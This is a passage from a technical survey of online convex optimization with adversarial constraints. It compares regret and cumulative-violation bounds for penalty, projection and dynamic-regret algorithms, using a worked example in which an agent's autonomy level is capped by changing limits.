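$$\Phi(Q_T) + V \cdot \text{Regret}_T \le \text{Regret}'_T,$$

where $\text{Regret}'_T$ is the regret on the surrogate losses. This is the *regret decomposition*. It reduces a problem with two goals to one with a single goal, and any algorithm with a suitable regret bound can handle the surrogate. The proof uses the common safe action only once, to set the comparator's penalty to zero in every round.

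### Inserting the gradient bound

The surrogate's slope depends on the weight, and the weight's eventual size can't be known in advance, so the algorithm needs step sizes that adapt to the gradients it has seen. Sinha and Vaze use a version of AdaGrad, which is online gradient descent with the step size $\eta_t = D/\sqrt{2S_t}$, where $S_t$ is the sum of the squared gradient lengths up to round $t$.

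The earlier proof for gradient descent extends to shrinking steps. It bounds the regret by $D^2/(2\eta_T)$ plus half the sum of $\eta_t$ times the squared gradient lengths. With these steps, each part is at most $D\sqrt{S_T/2}$, so

$$\text{Regret}'_T \le D\sqrt{2 S_T}.$$

In round $t$ the surrogate's gradient has length at most $(V + \Phi'(Q_t))/(2D)$. The running violation never falls, so the last weight is the largest, and replacing every earlier weight with it gives

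$$\Phi(Q_T) + V \cdot \text{Regret}_T \le \big(V + \Phi'(Q_T)\big)\sqrt{T}.$$

The rest of the argument is a choice of $\Phi$ and $V$.

### Quadratic and exponential potentials

Take $\Phi(x) = x^2$ first. The inequality becomes

$$Q_T^2 + V\cdot\text{Regret}_T \le V\sqrt{T} + 2Q_T\sqrt{T}.$$

Since $2Q_T\sqrt{T} - Q_T^2$ is never more than $T$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{T} + T/V$. This bound is of order $\sqrt{T}$ only if $V$ is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. But the scaled regret can be as low as $-T/2$, and with $V = \sqrt{T}$ this allows $Q_T^2$ to reach about $T^{3/2}/2$. The violation bound is then of order $T^{3/4}$.

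Now take $\Phi(x) = e^{\lambda x} - 1$, whose slope is $\lambda e^{\lambda x}$. Set $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$ and $V = 1$. The troublesome term $\Phi'(Q_T)\sqrt{T}$ equals exactly half of $e^{\lambda Q_T}$, so the left-hand side can absorb it:

$$\tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_T} + \text{Regret}_T \le \sqrt{T} + 1.$$

Dropping the exponential shows that the regret is at most $\sqrt{T} + 1$. Using $\text{Regret}_T \ge -T/2$ instead gives

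$$e^{\lambda Q_T} \le T + 2\sqrt{T} + 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_T \le 2\sqrt{T}\,\ln\!\big(T + 2\sqrt{T} + 2\big).$$

A very negative regret still allows some violation, but now only through a logarithm. In the original units, Sinha and Vaze state the result with slightly looser constants:

$$\text{regret} \le 2GD(\sqrt{T}+1), \qquad \text{violation} \le 4GD\sqrt{T}\,\ln\!\big(2(1+2T)\big).$$

They also construct problems with at least as many dimensions as rounds in which no algorithm can push either total below order $\sqrt{T}$.

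The constants matter for short horizons. With $G = D = 1$, a violation can never exceed 1 per round, so the violation bound is uninformative for horizons shorter than about 1,100 rounds. The bound is about 4,240 for 10,000 rounds, or 0.42 per round, and about 60,800 for a million rounds, or 0.06 per round. The quadratic potential with $V = \sqrt{T}$ gives a lower violation bound until between two and three million rounds, although its regret bound is about twice as high.

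If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, a quadratic potential is enough to reduce regret to order $\log T$ and keep violation to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. If regret is also nonnegative, violation is only of order $\log T$, so the bound allows the larger violation only when regret is negative.

### The penalty rule in the autonomy example

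Suppose the five limits 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 repeat for 10,000 rounds and the agent starts at 0.5, with $G = D = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.005$. After a safe round, the surrogate has slope $-1/2$, which increases autonomy. After an unsafe round, the slope is $(\Phi'(Q_t) - 1)/2$, so the agent reduces its autonomy only when the weight $\Phi'(Q_t)$ exceeds 1.

| Round | Action | Limit | Total violation | Weight | Slope | Next action |
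|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | −0.497 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.005 | −0.497 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.005 | −0.497 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.005 | −0.497 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 439.6 | 0.015 | −0.492 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 1,319.6 | 0.135 | −0.432 | 1 |
| 4,818 | 1 | 0.7 | 2,119.4 | 1.000 | just above 0 | just below 1 |

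The first step takes the agent to full autonomy, where it stays for nearly half of the deployment, breaking the limit in every round. The weight does not pass 1 until round 4,818. The agent then lowers its autonomy within a few hundred rounds and spends most of the remaining time near 0.6, which still exceeds two of the five limits. By the end, its total violation is about 2,500 and its loss is about 2,000. The common safe action 0.4 would have a loss of 6,000, so the agent's regret is about −4,000.

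This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a regret of 202 and a violation of 4,240. The example also shows that the analysis is fairly tight, because the agent can't turn back before its violation reaches $2\sqrt{T}\ln(4T)$, almost exactly half the violation bound.

Two simple agents from the first section do better here. The one that copies the last limit has a total violation of 800, and the one that plays the lowest limit yet seen has a total of 0.2. The copying agent's violation grows in proportion to $T$, so the penalty rule eventually does better than it. Over a million rounds of the same pattern, the totals are about 37,000 for the penalty rule and 80,000 for the copying agent. The lowest-limit agent's total is still far below both. It relies on remembering every past limit, and extending that idea to many dimensions requires the projection methods of the next section.

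Setting $V = 1$ causes much of the early damage because it makes the loss 200 times as heavy as the penalty at the start. The same proof works for any positive $V$ and gives a scaled regret of at most $\sqrt{T} + 1/V$. With $V = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the regret bound for this example rises from 202 to 400, but the agent turns back after a violation of 277 instead of 2,119, and the bound on its total violation falls to about 1,860. An operator who cares more about violations than about regret should therefore not treat the published parameters as neutral between the two.

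Sinha and Vaze tested their algorithm on credit card fraud detection, using 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The learner is a small neural network that updates after every transaction. Its loss is the prediction error on legitimate transactions, and its constraint requires near-certainty on fraudulent ones. Across different settings of $\lambda$, the area under the curve of true against false positives was about 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's convexity assumption, so this result is evidence that the method can work where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

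The cumulative violation in that experiment is less impressive, although it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It reaches roughly 350, which is tiny per transaction, but only the 492 frauds can cause a violation, and the average over them is about 0.7. A classifier that gave every fraud a probability of one-half would score about the same. When a limit matters only in rare rounds, averaging over all rounds understates how large the violations are in those rounds.

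### Guarantees at every time

Setting the growth rate to $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$ requires knowing $T$ in advance. It also makes the violation bound weak early on, since after $t$ rounds the bound is still of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The usual remedy is the *doubling trick*, in which the learner guesses a horizon, runs until it ends, then restarts with a guess twice as large. Each restart discards what the learner has learned.

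*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* avoids restarts by letting the growth rate $\lambda_t$ shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$. This creates a new difficulty. With a smaller $\lambda_t$, the potential of the same violation is lower, so the weights could fall and the last one might no longer dominate the sum. The algorithm compensates by inflating the running violation before each update:

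$$Q_t = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\lambda_t}\,Q_{t-1} + g_t^+(x_t).$$

The product $\lambda_t Q_t$ then never falls, and neither does the potential. $Q_t$ is now an overestimate of the violation, so a bound on $Q_t$ still bounds the violation. The rest of the proof still holds because the squares of the $\lambda_t$ sum to less than 1/4.

After every round $t$, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{t}$, and violation is at most of order $\sqrt{t}$ times logarithmic factors. Because of those factors, when $G = D = 1$ the explicit violation bound stays above the trivial limit of 1 per round until about four million rounds.

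### Random limits without a margin

The decomposition fails when the comparator is safe only in expectation. In the first section's coin-flip example, the action 0.6 meets the limit on average but still has an average violation of 0.1. The surrogate would penalize the comparator for this, so matching the comparator on the surrogate would no longer guarantee that the learner's regret and violation are both small.

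Yu and colleagues go back to the signed values of $g_t$, so slack and excess can cancel. They also fix the weight for round $t$ before the environment draws that round's limit. The weight and the limit are then independent given the past, so the comparator's expected penalty is at most zero.

With signed values, however, $Q$ can fall again, and replacing all weights with the last one is no longer valid. The sum of squared weights that comes from the gradient bound remains in the inequality. Yu and colleagues cancel it by subtracting a small amount $R_t$ from the running total in each round:

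$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - R_t.$$

They choose $R_t$ so that the weighted sum of these subtractions is at least as large as the leftover term. The subtraction acts as artificial slack, replacing the real slack that a Slater margin supplied in earlier proofs. It also means the algorithm tracks only part of the violation, because the true net violation is $Q_{T+1}$ plus the sum of all the $R_t$. If $R_t$ is too small, the weights are unstable, and if it is too large, the untracked part dominates. Their choice avoids both problems and yields the expected bounds given in the previous section.

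They also prove that, with probability at least $1-p$ for any chosen $p$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{\log(1/p)}$ and the net violation is of order $\sqrt{T}\log(T/p)$ plus a smaller term. This matters for a system that runs only once, because an expected value gives little information about a single run.

The same algorithm handles limits that drift arbitrarily if $g_t^+$ replaces $g_t$ and some action is safe in every round. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}$ and cumulative violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, again without needing $T$ in advance. The learner must still know which kind of limit it faces to decide whether to count slack.

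### Trading regret for less violation

In many safety applications, larger regret would be acceptable in exchange for fewer violations. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, prove regret of order $\sqrt{T} + T^\beta$ with violation of order $T^{1-\beta}$, up to logarithmic factors and the dimension. The operator chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1/2$, both totals are near $\sqrt{T}$. At $\beta = 3/4$ and a million rounds, the orders are about 32,000 for regret and 32 for violation, ignoring constants and logarithms.

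The improvement comes from *small-loss* regret bounds, which depend on the comparator's total loss instead of the number of rounds. Suppose there are no losses, only nonnegative constraint functions that are *smooth*, meaning their slopes change at a rate of at most $M$. For an action that is safe in every round, the constraint values then sum to zero. Online gradient descent with adaptive steps keeps the total violation below $4D^2M$, regardless of the number of rounds.

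With losses included, the comparator's total surrogate loss is at most $T$, no matter how heavy the penalty becomes, because the comparator never pays it. Ignoring constants, the surrogate's regret is then at most

$$\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{\Phi'(Q_T)\,T} + \Phi'(Q_T).$$

The 2024 proof had $\Phi'(Q_T)\sqrt{T}$ instead, which limited $\lambda$ to order $1/\sqrt{T}$, but now $\lambda$ can be much larger. With the potential $e^{\lambda x}$, the left-hand side of the decomposition absorbs the last term if $\lambda$ is below a small constant. The middle term is $\sqrt{\lambda T}\,e^{\lambda Q_T/2}$, which exceeds half of $e^{\lambda Q_T}$ by at most $\lambda T/2$. The regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{T} + \lambda T$, and the violation is of order $(\log T)/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = T^{\beta - 1}$ gives the stated trade-off.

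For smooth functions, the algorithm still needs only one gradient step and one projection per round. But the violation $\max\{0, x - c_t\}$ in the autonomy example isn't smooth, because it has a corner at the limit. Squaring it would remove the corner, but the guarantee would then cover squared violations, which count an excess of 0.1 as only 0.01.

For functions with corners, Sinha and Vaze cover the action set with a grid that has a point within $1/T$ of every action. They give each point a weight that shrinks exponentially as its past surrogate loss grows, and the learner plays the weighted average of the points. By convexity, the learner's loss and violation are no higher than the weighted averages of the points' losses and violations, apart from small rounding errors.

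The computation per round grows like $T^d$ in $d$ dimensions. For 10,000 rounds and a set of diameter 1, Sinha and Vaze's bound on the grid size is about 20,000 points in one dimension and about $10^{43}$ in ten. Even in one dimension, the constants delay the benefit. With the published settings and $\beta = 1$, the most cautious choice, the weight grows by about 0.005 per unit of violation, only twice the rate of the 2024 algorithm in the autonomy example. The method is more practical when the learner chooses among a modest number $N$ of fixed options, one of which is always safe. The computation per round is then proportional to $N$, and the violation bound grows only with $\log N$. Sinha and Vaze left open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same tradeoff in low dimensions without smoothness.

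## Can the total violation be made much smaller?

In the last section's example, the penalty rule broke its limits by a total of about 2,500, while an agent that never exceeded the lowest limit it had seen broke them by only 0.2. The penalty rule keeps track of only the running violation, not where the limits were. Remembering every past limit greatly reduces the total violation when some action is safe in every round, although the benefit depends on the number of dimensions and the shape of the limits.

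### Sets that can only shrink

Let $S_t$ be the set of actions that satisfy every limit seen up to round $t$:

$$S_t = \{x \in X : g_1(x) \le 0, \dots, g_t(x) \le 0\}, \qquad S_0 = X.$$

A new limit can remove actions from this set but can't add any, so each set contains the next one. Each $S_t$ is convex because it is an intersection of convex sets, and it is never empty because the common safe action belongs to all of them.

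Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, use these sets in a very simple algorithm. After each round, the learner takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then projects onto the current intersection:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S_t}\big(x_t - \eta_t \nabla f_t(x_t)\big), \qquad \eta_t = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{t}}.$$

The loss includes no penalty term. The usual proof for gradient descent still gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, because the comparator lies in every $S_t$.

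Since $x_t$ lies in $S_{t-1}$, it satisfies all the old limits and can violate only the newest one. The violation is at most $G$ times the distance from $x_t$ to $S_t$. Bounding the total violation therefore reduces to the geometric question of how far, in total, a shrinking convex set can push a point that starts each round inside it.

### One dimension

In the autonomy example, $S_t$ is the interval from 0 to the lowest limit seen so far. With the five repeating limits, every gradient step pushes the agent upward and every projection returns it to that lowest limit. The method therefore plays the same as the lowest-limit agent, and its total violation stays at 0.2 however long the game lasts.

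In one dimension, the total violation stays bounded for every sequence of limits and losses. If the agent is a distance $p$ outside the new interval, the new limit has just cut off a piece at least $p$ long. The losses can move the agent back and forth, but they can't restore a piece that has been cut off, so the pieces don't overlap. Their total length is at most $D$, so the total violation is at most $GD$, which is 1 in this example.

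By contrast, Vaze and Sinha prove that the violation of the 2024 penalty algorithm can reach order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in one dimension, even if the loss and the limit never change.

With this improvement, the projecting agent's loss over 10,000 rounds is about three times the penalty rule's, although the agent's regret is still slightly negative. The penalty rule's loss is lower mostly because it breaks limits.

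### Boxes and slanted cuts

Suppose the operator limits the agent's autonomy and its spending, and each limit caps only one of them. The safe set is then a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Each violation shortens at least one side, so the one-dimensional argument still works. For such boxes in $d$ dimensions, Vaze and Sinha bound the total violation by $d^{3/2}GD$, which is about 5.2 for three quantities when $G = D = 1$. They prove the same bound when all the sets are spheres.

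Limits that trade one quantity against the other are harder to handle. A rule that allows less autonomy when spending is high cuts the set at a slant, and successive cuts can come at different angles. For general shapes, Vaze and Sinha track the set's *average width*, its extent averaged over all directions. Each projection reduces this width, but the reduction can be tiny if the set is broad and the cut is shallow. Their bound $\mathcal{V}$ therefore depends on the shapes that occur, and they have no worst-case value for it. So they combine the method with the penalty algorithm, switching if the violation grows too large. This guarantees whichever bound is smaller, $\mathcal{V}$ or order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

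### Two dimensions: losing perimeter or area

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) gives a worst-case bound for two dimensions by tracking area as well as perimeter. The older analysis tracked average width, which for a flat shape is the perimeter divided by $\pi$, so in effect it tracked only the perimeter.

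Let $p$ be the distance from the action to the new set $S_t$. Draw a line through the nearest point of $S_t$, at right angles to the direction of the projection. All of $S_t$ lies on the far side of this line. Let $w$ be the length of the part of the line inside the old set $S_{t-1}$. The action and the two ends of that segment form a triangle with base $w$ and height $p$. The triangle was inside the old set and is outside the new one, which gives two facts:

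- The area falls by at least $\tfrac12 pw$, the area of the triangle.
- The perimeter falls by at least $\sqrt{p^2 + w^2/4} - w/2$, because the cut replaces two sides of the triangle with its base.

With $p = 0.01$, no cut width $w$ makes the losses in both perimeter and area negligible. A wide cut of $w = 1$ may reduce the perimeter by only 0.0001, but it reduces the area by at least 0.005. A narrow cut of $w = 0.01$ may reduce the area by only 0.00005, but it reduces the perimeter by at least 0.006.

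To combine them, consider the perimeter plus $2/D$ times the area. This quantity never increases. It starts at no more than $\tfrac32\pi D$, since a set of diameter $D$ has a perimeter of at most $\pi D$ and an area of at most $\tfrac{\pi}{4}D^2$. The width $w$ that minimizes the larger of the two losses still leaves a loss of at least $p^{3/2}/\sqrt{2D}$. Summing over all rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{3/2} \le \tfrac32\sqrt2\,\pi\, D^{3/2}.$$

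Under this budget, the total distance is largest when the learner is outside the new set in every round by the same small amount, of order $T^{-2/3}$. Hölder's inequality makes this precise, and the result is

$$\text{violation} \le 4GD\,T^{1/3}.$$

For $G = D = 1$, this bound is about 86 after 10,000 rounds and 400 after a million. The bounds for the 2024 penalty algorithm were about 4,240 and 60,800. The result also matters because, according to Balasundaram and colleagues, researchers widely believed that no algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ could keep the violation below order $\sqrt{T}$ in two or more dimensions.

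The proof doesn't extend easily to three or more dimensions. Perimeter and area have natural substitutes there, such as surface area and volume, but Balasundaram and colleagues report that the obvious combinations give bounds worse than $\sqrt{T}$. The proof also treats every round separately, so it allows for a shallow cut in every round, whether or not the learner could be in the wrong place each time.

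### Any dimension: paths that keep getting closer

A different geometric result bounds the length of the whole path when the path is *self-contracted*, meaning that it never moves away from a point it will visit later. Formally, for any three points $a$, $b$ and $c$ in order, $b$ is at least as close to $c$ as $a$ is. *Rectifiability of Self-contracted curves in the Euclidean space and applications* (2012) proves that the length of such a path, however many steps it has, is at most $C_d$ times its diameter, where $C_d$ depends only on the dimension.

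Repeated projection onto shrinking convex sets produces this kind of path. A projection onto $S_t$ never increases the distance to any point in $S_t$, and all later points lie in $S_t$ because the sets are nested. *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (Böhm and Daniilidis, 2020) gives successive projections onto the nested level sets of a convex function as an example. So if there are no losses and the learner only has to satisfy the limits, its total violation is at most $C_dGD$. Vaze and Sinha had already proved a constant bound for that case.

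Gradient steps can stop the path from being self-contracted, since a loss can pull the learner away from a point to which it will later return. Adding a counter to the path fixes this. The counter falls by the length of each gradient step, and the distance between two points on the path is redefined as the ordinary distance plus the difference between their counters. A step of length $\epsilon$ may take the learner up to $\epsilon$ further from a later action, but it also brings the counter $\epsilon$ closer to its later value. The combined distance therefore doesn't grow, and the extended path is self-contracted. Böhm and Daniilidis note that the finite-length result also holds for other ways of measuring distance in finitely many dimensions, including this one.

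The total violation is then at most a constant times $D$ plus the combined length of the gradient steps. Step $t$ has length at most $D/\sqrt{t}$, so the lengths add up to at most $2D\sqrt{T}$ and the violation is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Sarkar and Sinha proved this bound, which holds in any dimension, in *Improved guarantees for constrained online convex optimization via self-contraction* (May 2026). They also proved a violation bound of order $\log T$ for strongly convex losses, where the steps shrink like $1/t$ and their total length grows only like $\log T$.

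For ordinary convex losses in many dimensions, this means the projection method only matches the best penalty methods. *Optimal Bounds for Adversarial Constrained Online Convex Optimization* had already reached order $\sqrt{T}$ for both totals in 2025, using a surrogate loss with a minimum penalty on violations. Projection is clearly better in one or two dimensions, for limits with simple shapes and for strongly convex losses.

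### A sequence that defeats this method

In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the projection method's violation stays below a constant in two dimensions, but they had disproved this by July. In *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) construct losses and limits that force the method to a violation of order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ in every dimension $d \ge 2$, which is $T^{1/4}$ in two dimensions.

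The two-dimensional version takes place on a disc. Ignoring constants, for a million rounds it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 concentric circles between the edge of the disc and half its radius, and mark about 32 points on each.
2. Start the agent on a marked point of the outermost circle. Reveal a new limit, a straight cut that touches the next circle in. It removes a shallow cap with the agent's point at its center and leaves all the other marked points on the circle safe.
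3. The agent has now broken the limit by about 1/1,000, and the projection moves it inward. Over the next 32 rounds or so, the losses pull it along to the next marked point.
4. Repeat the cut there. When a circle has no marked points left, continue on the next one.

The roughly 32,000 cuts together produce a total violation of about 32. More marked points would allow more cuts, but the caps would start to overlap and a single cut would remove several points at once. The spacing also has to match the length of the agent's steps, which is about 1/1,000 by the end.

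The inner half of the disc stays safe throughout, so the agent always has safe actions available. It still violates the constraint repeatedly because the losses are lower at the edge.

The construction also shows where the $T^{1/3}$ proof may be loose. If only $N$ rounds are unsafe, the same proof gives a bound of order $N^{1/3}$. Here $N$ is of order $T^{3/4}$, so the bound is of order $T^{1/4}$, which matches the violation that occurs. The construction therefore uses the whole perimeter and area budget, and the remaining gap comes from the rounds the agent spends traveling between cuts. An opponent would have to make nearly every round unsafe to reach $T^{1/3}$, and nobody has shown whether that is possible.

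| Dimensions $d$ | Forced violation | Value at $T = 10^6$ | Upper bound | Value at $T = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $T^{1/4}$ | 32 | $T^{1/3}$ | 100 |
| 3 | $T^{1/3}$ | 100 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| 10 | $T^{9/20}$ | 501 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

As $d$ grows, the forced exponent approaches 1/2, so no bound with a smaller exponent can hold for this method in every dimension. But the values in the table ignore constants, which are extremely small here. In ten dimensions, the factor in front of $T^{9/20}$ in the proof is below $10^{-27}$. The construction therefore establishes how fast the violation can grow, but gives no useful estimate of the violation's size in a ten-dimensional system running for a million rounds.

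### When the loss stays fixed

The opponent in the July construction needs losses that change direction, to lead the agent from one marked point to the next. In *Convex Optimization with Nested Evolving Feasible Sets*, Krishna M., Balasundaram and Vaze (2026) study the case where the loss is fixed and only the safe set shrinks. Their learner sees each set before it acts and must always stay inside, so it has no violations, and the aim is to limit both its regret and how far it moves. For a convex loss, they get regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ with total movement of order $T^\beta$, for any $\beta$ in $(0, 1]$. If the loss is strongly convex, or *sharp* (it rises at least in proportion to the distance from its minimum), their algorithm Frugal has zero regret and total movement of order $\log T$. They also prove that any algorithm with sublinear regret must move a distance of at least order $\log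 T$ in the worst case.

Zero regret is possible because the comparator must lie in the last and smallest set, while the learner can choose from the larger sets in earlier rounds.

These results extend to a learner that sees each limit too late, if it plays in each round what Frugal would have played one round earlier. Its violation in each round is then at most $G$ times the distance that Frugal moves, so the total is of order $\log T$. Since the loss is fixed, the delay raises the regret by no more than $GD$. If its loss has one of these two shapes, a system with a stable objective and limits that only accumulate can therefore do much better than the general theory suggests.

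### What binds every algorithm

The July construction depends on the step sizes and projections of one method. A learner that kept some distance from the boundary might avoid most of the cuts. In a related problem, *nested convex body chasing*, the learner only has to stay inside a shrinking set while moving as little as possible, and the best methods move to a central point of each new set. Vaze and Sinha explain that this approach doesn't carry over directly because the losses may be lowest near the boundary, so a learner that stays in the middle can have high regret.

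The lower bound known for all algorithms is much weaker. Combining earlier results, Balasundaram and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{T}$ or violation below order $\sqrt{d}$. An example illustrates the violation bound. Let $X$ be a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length $1/\sqrt{d}$ and diameter 1. In each of the first $d$ rounds, a coin flip decides whether one new coordinate must be at its highest or lowest value, and the violation is the distance from that value. The learner chooses before the flip, so it is off by half a side on average, whatever it chooses. After $d$ rounds the expected total violation is $\sqrt{d}/2$. One corner of the cube satisfies all the constraints, so a common safe action exists.

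This opponent has nothing new to reveal once it has used every coordinate, so in a fixed dimension the bound doesn't grow with $T$. That is why the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound of Sinha and Vaze needed so many dimensions. For two dimensions and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the best achievable violation could therefore be anything from a constant to $T^{1/3}$.

### The bounds side by side

All the algorithms below assume convex functions with bounded slopes and a common safe action. The last two columns ignore constants and dimension factors.

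| Method | Further assumptions | Regret | Violation | Main cost per round | Regret at $T = 10^6$ | Violation at $T = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neely and Yu | Slater margin | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ (net) | convex optimization problem | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guo and colleagues | none | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | convex optimization problem | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | none | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ | projection onto $X$ | 1,000 | 13,800 |
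| *Optimal Bounds for Adversarial Constrained Online Convex Optimization* | none | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | update on a surrogate loss | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2025, with $\beta = 3/4$ | none | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/4}$ | order $T^d$ operations | 31,600 | 32 |
| Gradient step plus projection | $d = 1$, or boxes or spheres | $\sqrt{T}$ | constant | projection onto $S_t$ | 1,000 | 1 |
| Gradient step plus projection | $d = 2$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | projection onto $S_t$ | 1,000 | 100 |
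| Gradient step plus projection | none | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | projection onto $S_t$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gradient step plus projection | strongly convex losses | $\log T$ | $\log T$ | projection onto $S_t$ | 14 | 14 |

The two kinds of projection in the table can require very different amounts of computation. Vaze and Sinha's own comparison lists their method as requiring one projection onto $X$, the same as the 2024 penalty algorithm. But the method projects onto $S_t$, which may have a face for every limit seen so far. This isn't a problem for boxes, because the learner only has to store the tightest cap in each direction. For slanted cuts, a projection late in a million-round deployment could involve hundreds of thousands of inequalities. The method also needs to see the whole safe set after each round, whereas the penalty algorithm needs only the size of the violation and the slopes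 at the action it took.

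## What happens when no single action stays safe throughout?

The algorithms in the last two sections rely on a common safe action. In the autonomy example, no such action exists if some rounds cap autonomy at 0.4 and others require at least 0.6 because the agent has to act quickly.

### A coin flip that defeats every algorithm

In each round, after the agent has chosen $x$, a fair coin decides whether the safe set is $x \le 0.4$ or $x \ge 0.6$. The constraint function is $x - 0.4$ in the first case and $0.6 - x$ in the second, so the expected violation is

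$$\tfrac12\max\{0,\,x-0.4\} + \tfrac12\max\{0,\,0.6-x\}.$$

Between 0.4 and 0.6, the two terms add up to 0.1. Below 0.4 the second term alone exceeds 0.1, and above 0.6 the first does. Past flips carry no information about the next flip, so neither memory nor randomization helps. Every algorithm therefore has an expected total violation of at least $0.1T$.

Every round has a safe action, and an agent that saw the coin before acting would never break a limit. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) studies a problem of this kind, in which the limits are on how stale a data feed may become. Its learner projects its action onto the current safe set in every round.

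Weakening the requirement on the comparator doesn't help either. For randomly drawn constraints, Yu and colleagues ask only that the comparator be safe in expectation. Here the two constraint functions average to 0.1 at every $x$, so no action meets even that requirement. A sublinear bound on violation is therefore possible only under some restriction on how the safe set moves.

### Comparators that move

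Without a common safe action, static regret has no comparator. Supantha and Sinha therefore use dynamic regret and assume only that each round's safe set,

$$X_t = \{x \in X : g_t(x) \le 0\},$$

contains at least one action. Their comparators are *safe sequences* $u = (u_1, \dots, u_T)$, with each $u_t$ in $X_t$. The path length of a sequence is

$$P(u) = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|,$$

and a universal dynamic regret bound limits $\sum_t \big(f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t)\big)$ for every safe sequence $u$ at once, by an amount that may depend on $P(u)$. Some such dependence is necessary. As *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) explains, a comparator that may change arbitrarily in every round can have zero loss even when the losses are completely unpredictable.

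Zinkevich's 2003 paper on online gradient descent already contained a regret bound in terms of path length, according to *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026). The proof from the first section needs one extra step. After each update, the comparator moves from $u_t$ to $u_{t+1}$, which raises its squared distance to the learner by at most $2D\|u_{t+1}-u_t\|$. Adding these increases gives

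$$\text{regret} \le \frac{D^2 + 2D\,P(u)}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

With the best step size $\eta$, this is $G\sqrt{(D^2 + 2D\,P(u))\,T}$. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026) gives this order as the best possible rate for unconstrained problems and notes that it is sublinear precisely when the path length $P(u)$ grows more slowly than $DT$.

The best step size depends on $P(u)$, so no single step size suits all comparators. The usual solution, from the Ader algorithm, is to run several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with a step size tuned for a different value of $\sqrt{1+P}$ (1, 2, 4, 8, ...). The learner plays a weighted average of their actions, giving more weight to copies with lower past losses. Because the values double, 11 copies are enough for a million rounds when $D = 1$. Averaging adds only a factor of order $\log\log T$ to the regret bound.

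### A penalty that makes the minimizer safe

The earlier penalty methods had to raise the penalty with the running violation, because regret could be negative. Supantha and Sinha avoid this with a fixed penalty that depends on the distance to the current safe set:

$$\tilde f_t(x) = f_t(x) + 2G\,\text{dist}(x, X_t).$$

Let $v$ be the safe action nearest to any unsafe action $x$, at distance $r$. Moving from $x$ to $v$ removes a penalty of $2Gr$ and raises the loss by at most $Gr$, so $\tilde f_t$ falls by at least $Gr$. Therefore, no unsafe action can minimize $\tilde f_t$. The penalty is zero on the safe set, so the minimizer of $\tilde f_t$ is the best safe action of the round, $x_t^*$.

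The surrogate loss also includes the violation itself:

$$\hat f_t(x) = f_t(x) + g_t^+(x) + 2G\,\text{dist}(x, X_t).$$

Its slope is at most $4G$ however the game goes, so Ader can handle it. For any safe sequence $u$, both penalty terms are zero and $\hat f_t(u_t) = f_t(u_t)$. Ader's guarantee then reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^+(x_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tilde f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t)\big) \le B\sqrt{(1+P(u))\,T},$$

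where $B$ is of order $GD\log\log T$. Both results follow from this inequality.

To bound the regret, we can drop the first sum, which is never negative, and use $\tilde f_t \ge f_t$. The regret against any safe sequence $u$ is then at most $B\sqrt{(1+P(u))T}$, where $P(u)$ is the path length of $u$.

To bound the violation, we set $u_t = x_t^*$. Since $x_t^*$ minimizes $\tilde f_t$, the second sum can't be negative, so the cumulative violation is at most $B\sqrt{(1+P^*)T}$, where $P^*$ is the path length of the sequence of best safe actions.

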